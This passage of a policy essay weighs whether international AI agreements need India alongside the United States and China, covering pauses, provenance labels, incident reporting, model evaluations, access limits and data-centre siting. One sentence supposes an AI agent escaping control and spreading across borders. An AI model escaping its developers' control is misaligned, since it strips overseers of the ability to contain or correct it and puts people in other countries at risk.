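One view is that an agreement needs to include only the countries that build frontier models. The United States and China have nearly all the leading developers and most of the computing power. If both required a safety test before training, almost every frontier model would have to pass it. Two governments can also act faster than a hundred. The talks on autonomous weapons show how slowly a large group moves when every member can block a decision.

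The opposing view is that rules will fail without large countries that mainly use AI rather than build it. Harm often occurs far from where the AI was developed, and the developer's government may not hear about it or may care less when the victims are foreigners. DFRLab argues that universal participation is essential to the legitimacy of any rules. Yoshua Bengio, who leads the International AI Safety Report, told Nolan that the world should avoid having "two hegemons who each control part of the world".

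How much India's participation matters depends on the agreement. Pauses and licensing mostly don't require it today, because two governments could stop most frontier training without India's consent. Provenance standards do require it, because they would be weak if platforms ignored the labels in a market of more than a billion people. Incident reporting also needs wide membership, because nobody can know in advance where an escaped agent will go.

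Evaluating advanced models and limiting access to them both require cooperation between India and countries such as the United States and Britain. American and British officials can test a model's hacking skills by themselves, but they are badly placed to find out whether its safeguards fail in Bengali. A limit on access works only if every country that holds the model protects it. An agreement would need to give India both access and security duties, because access without those duties would be risky, and Indian officials would have little reason to enforce the duties without access.

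The case for relying on developers' home governments will probably weaken. If India builds even part of the data-centre capacity its companies have promised, a laboratory facing strict limits at home could try to train its next model there. The United States could respond by restricting chip exports, but chips already installed would keep working. Agreeing on rules with India would be easier before those data centres are full, because afterwards India would be asked to turn away its best customers.

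The United States and China could still open their incident channel now and let other countries receive its warnings later, if they design it for more than two users. The next AI summit, which Switzerland will host in Geneva in 2027 according to Brookings, would be a natural place for India to ask for that access.
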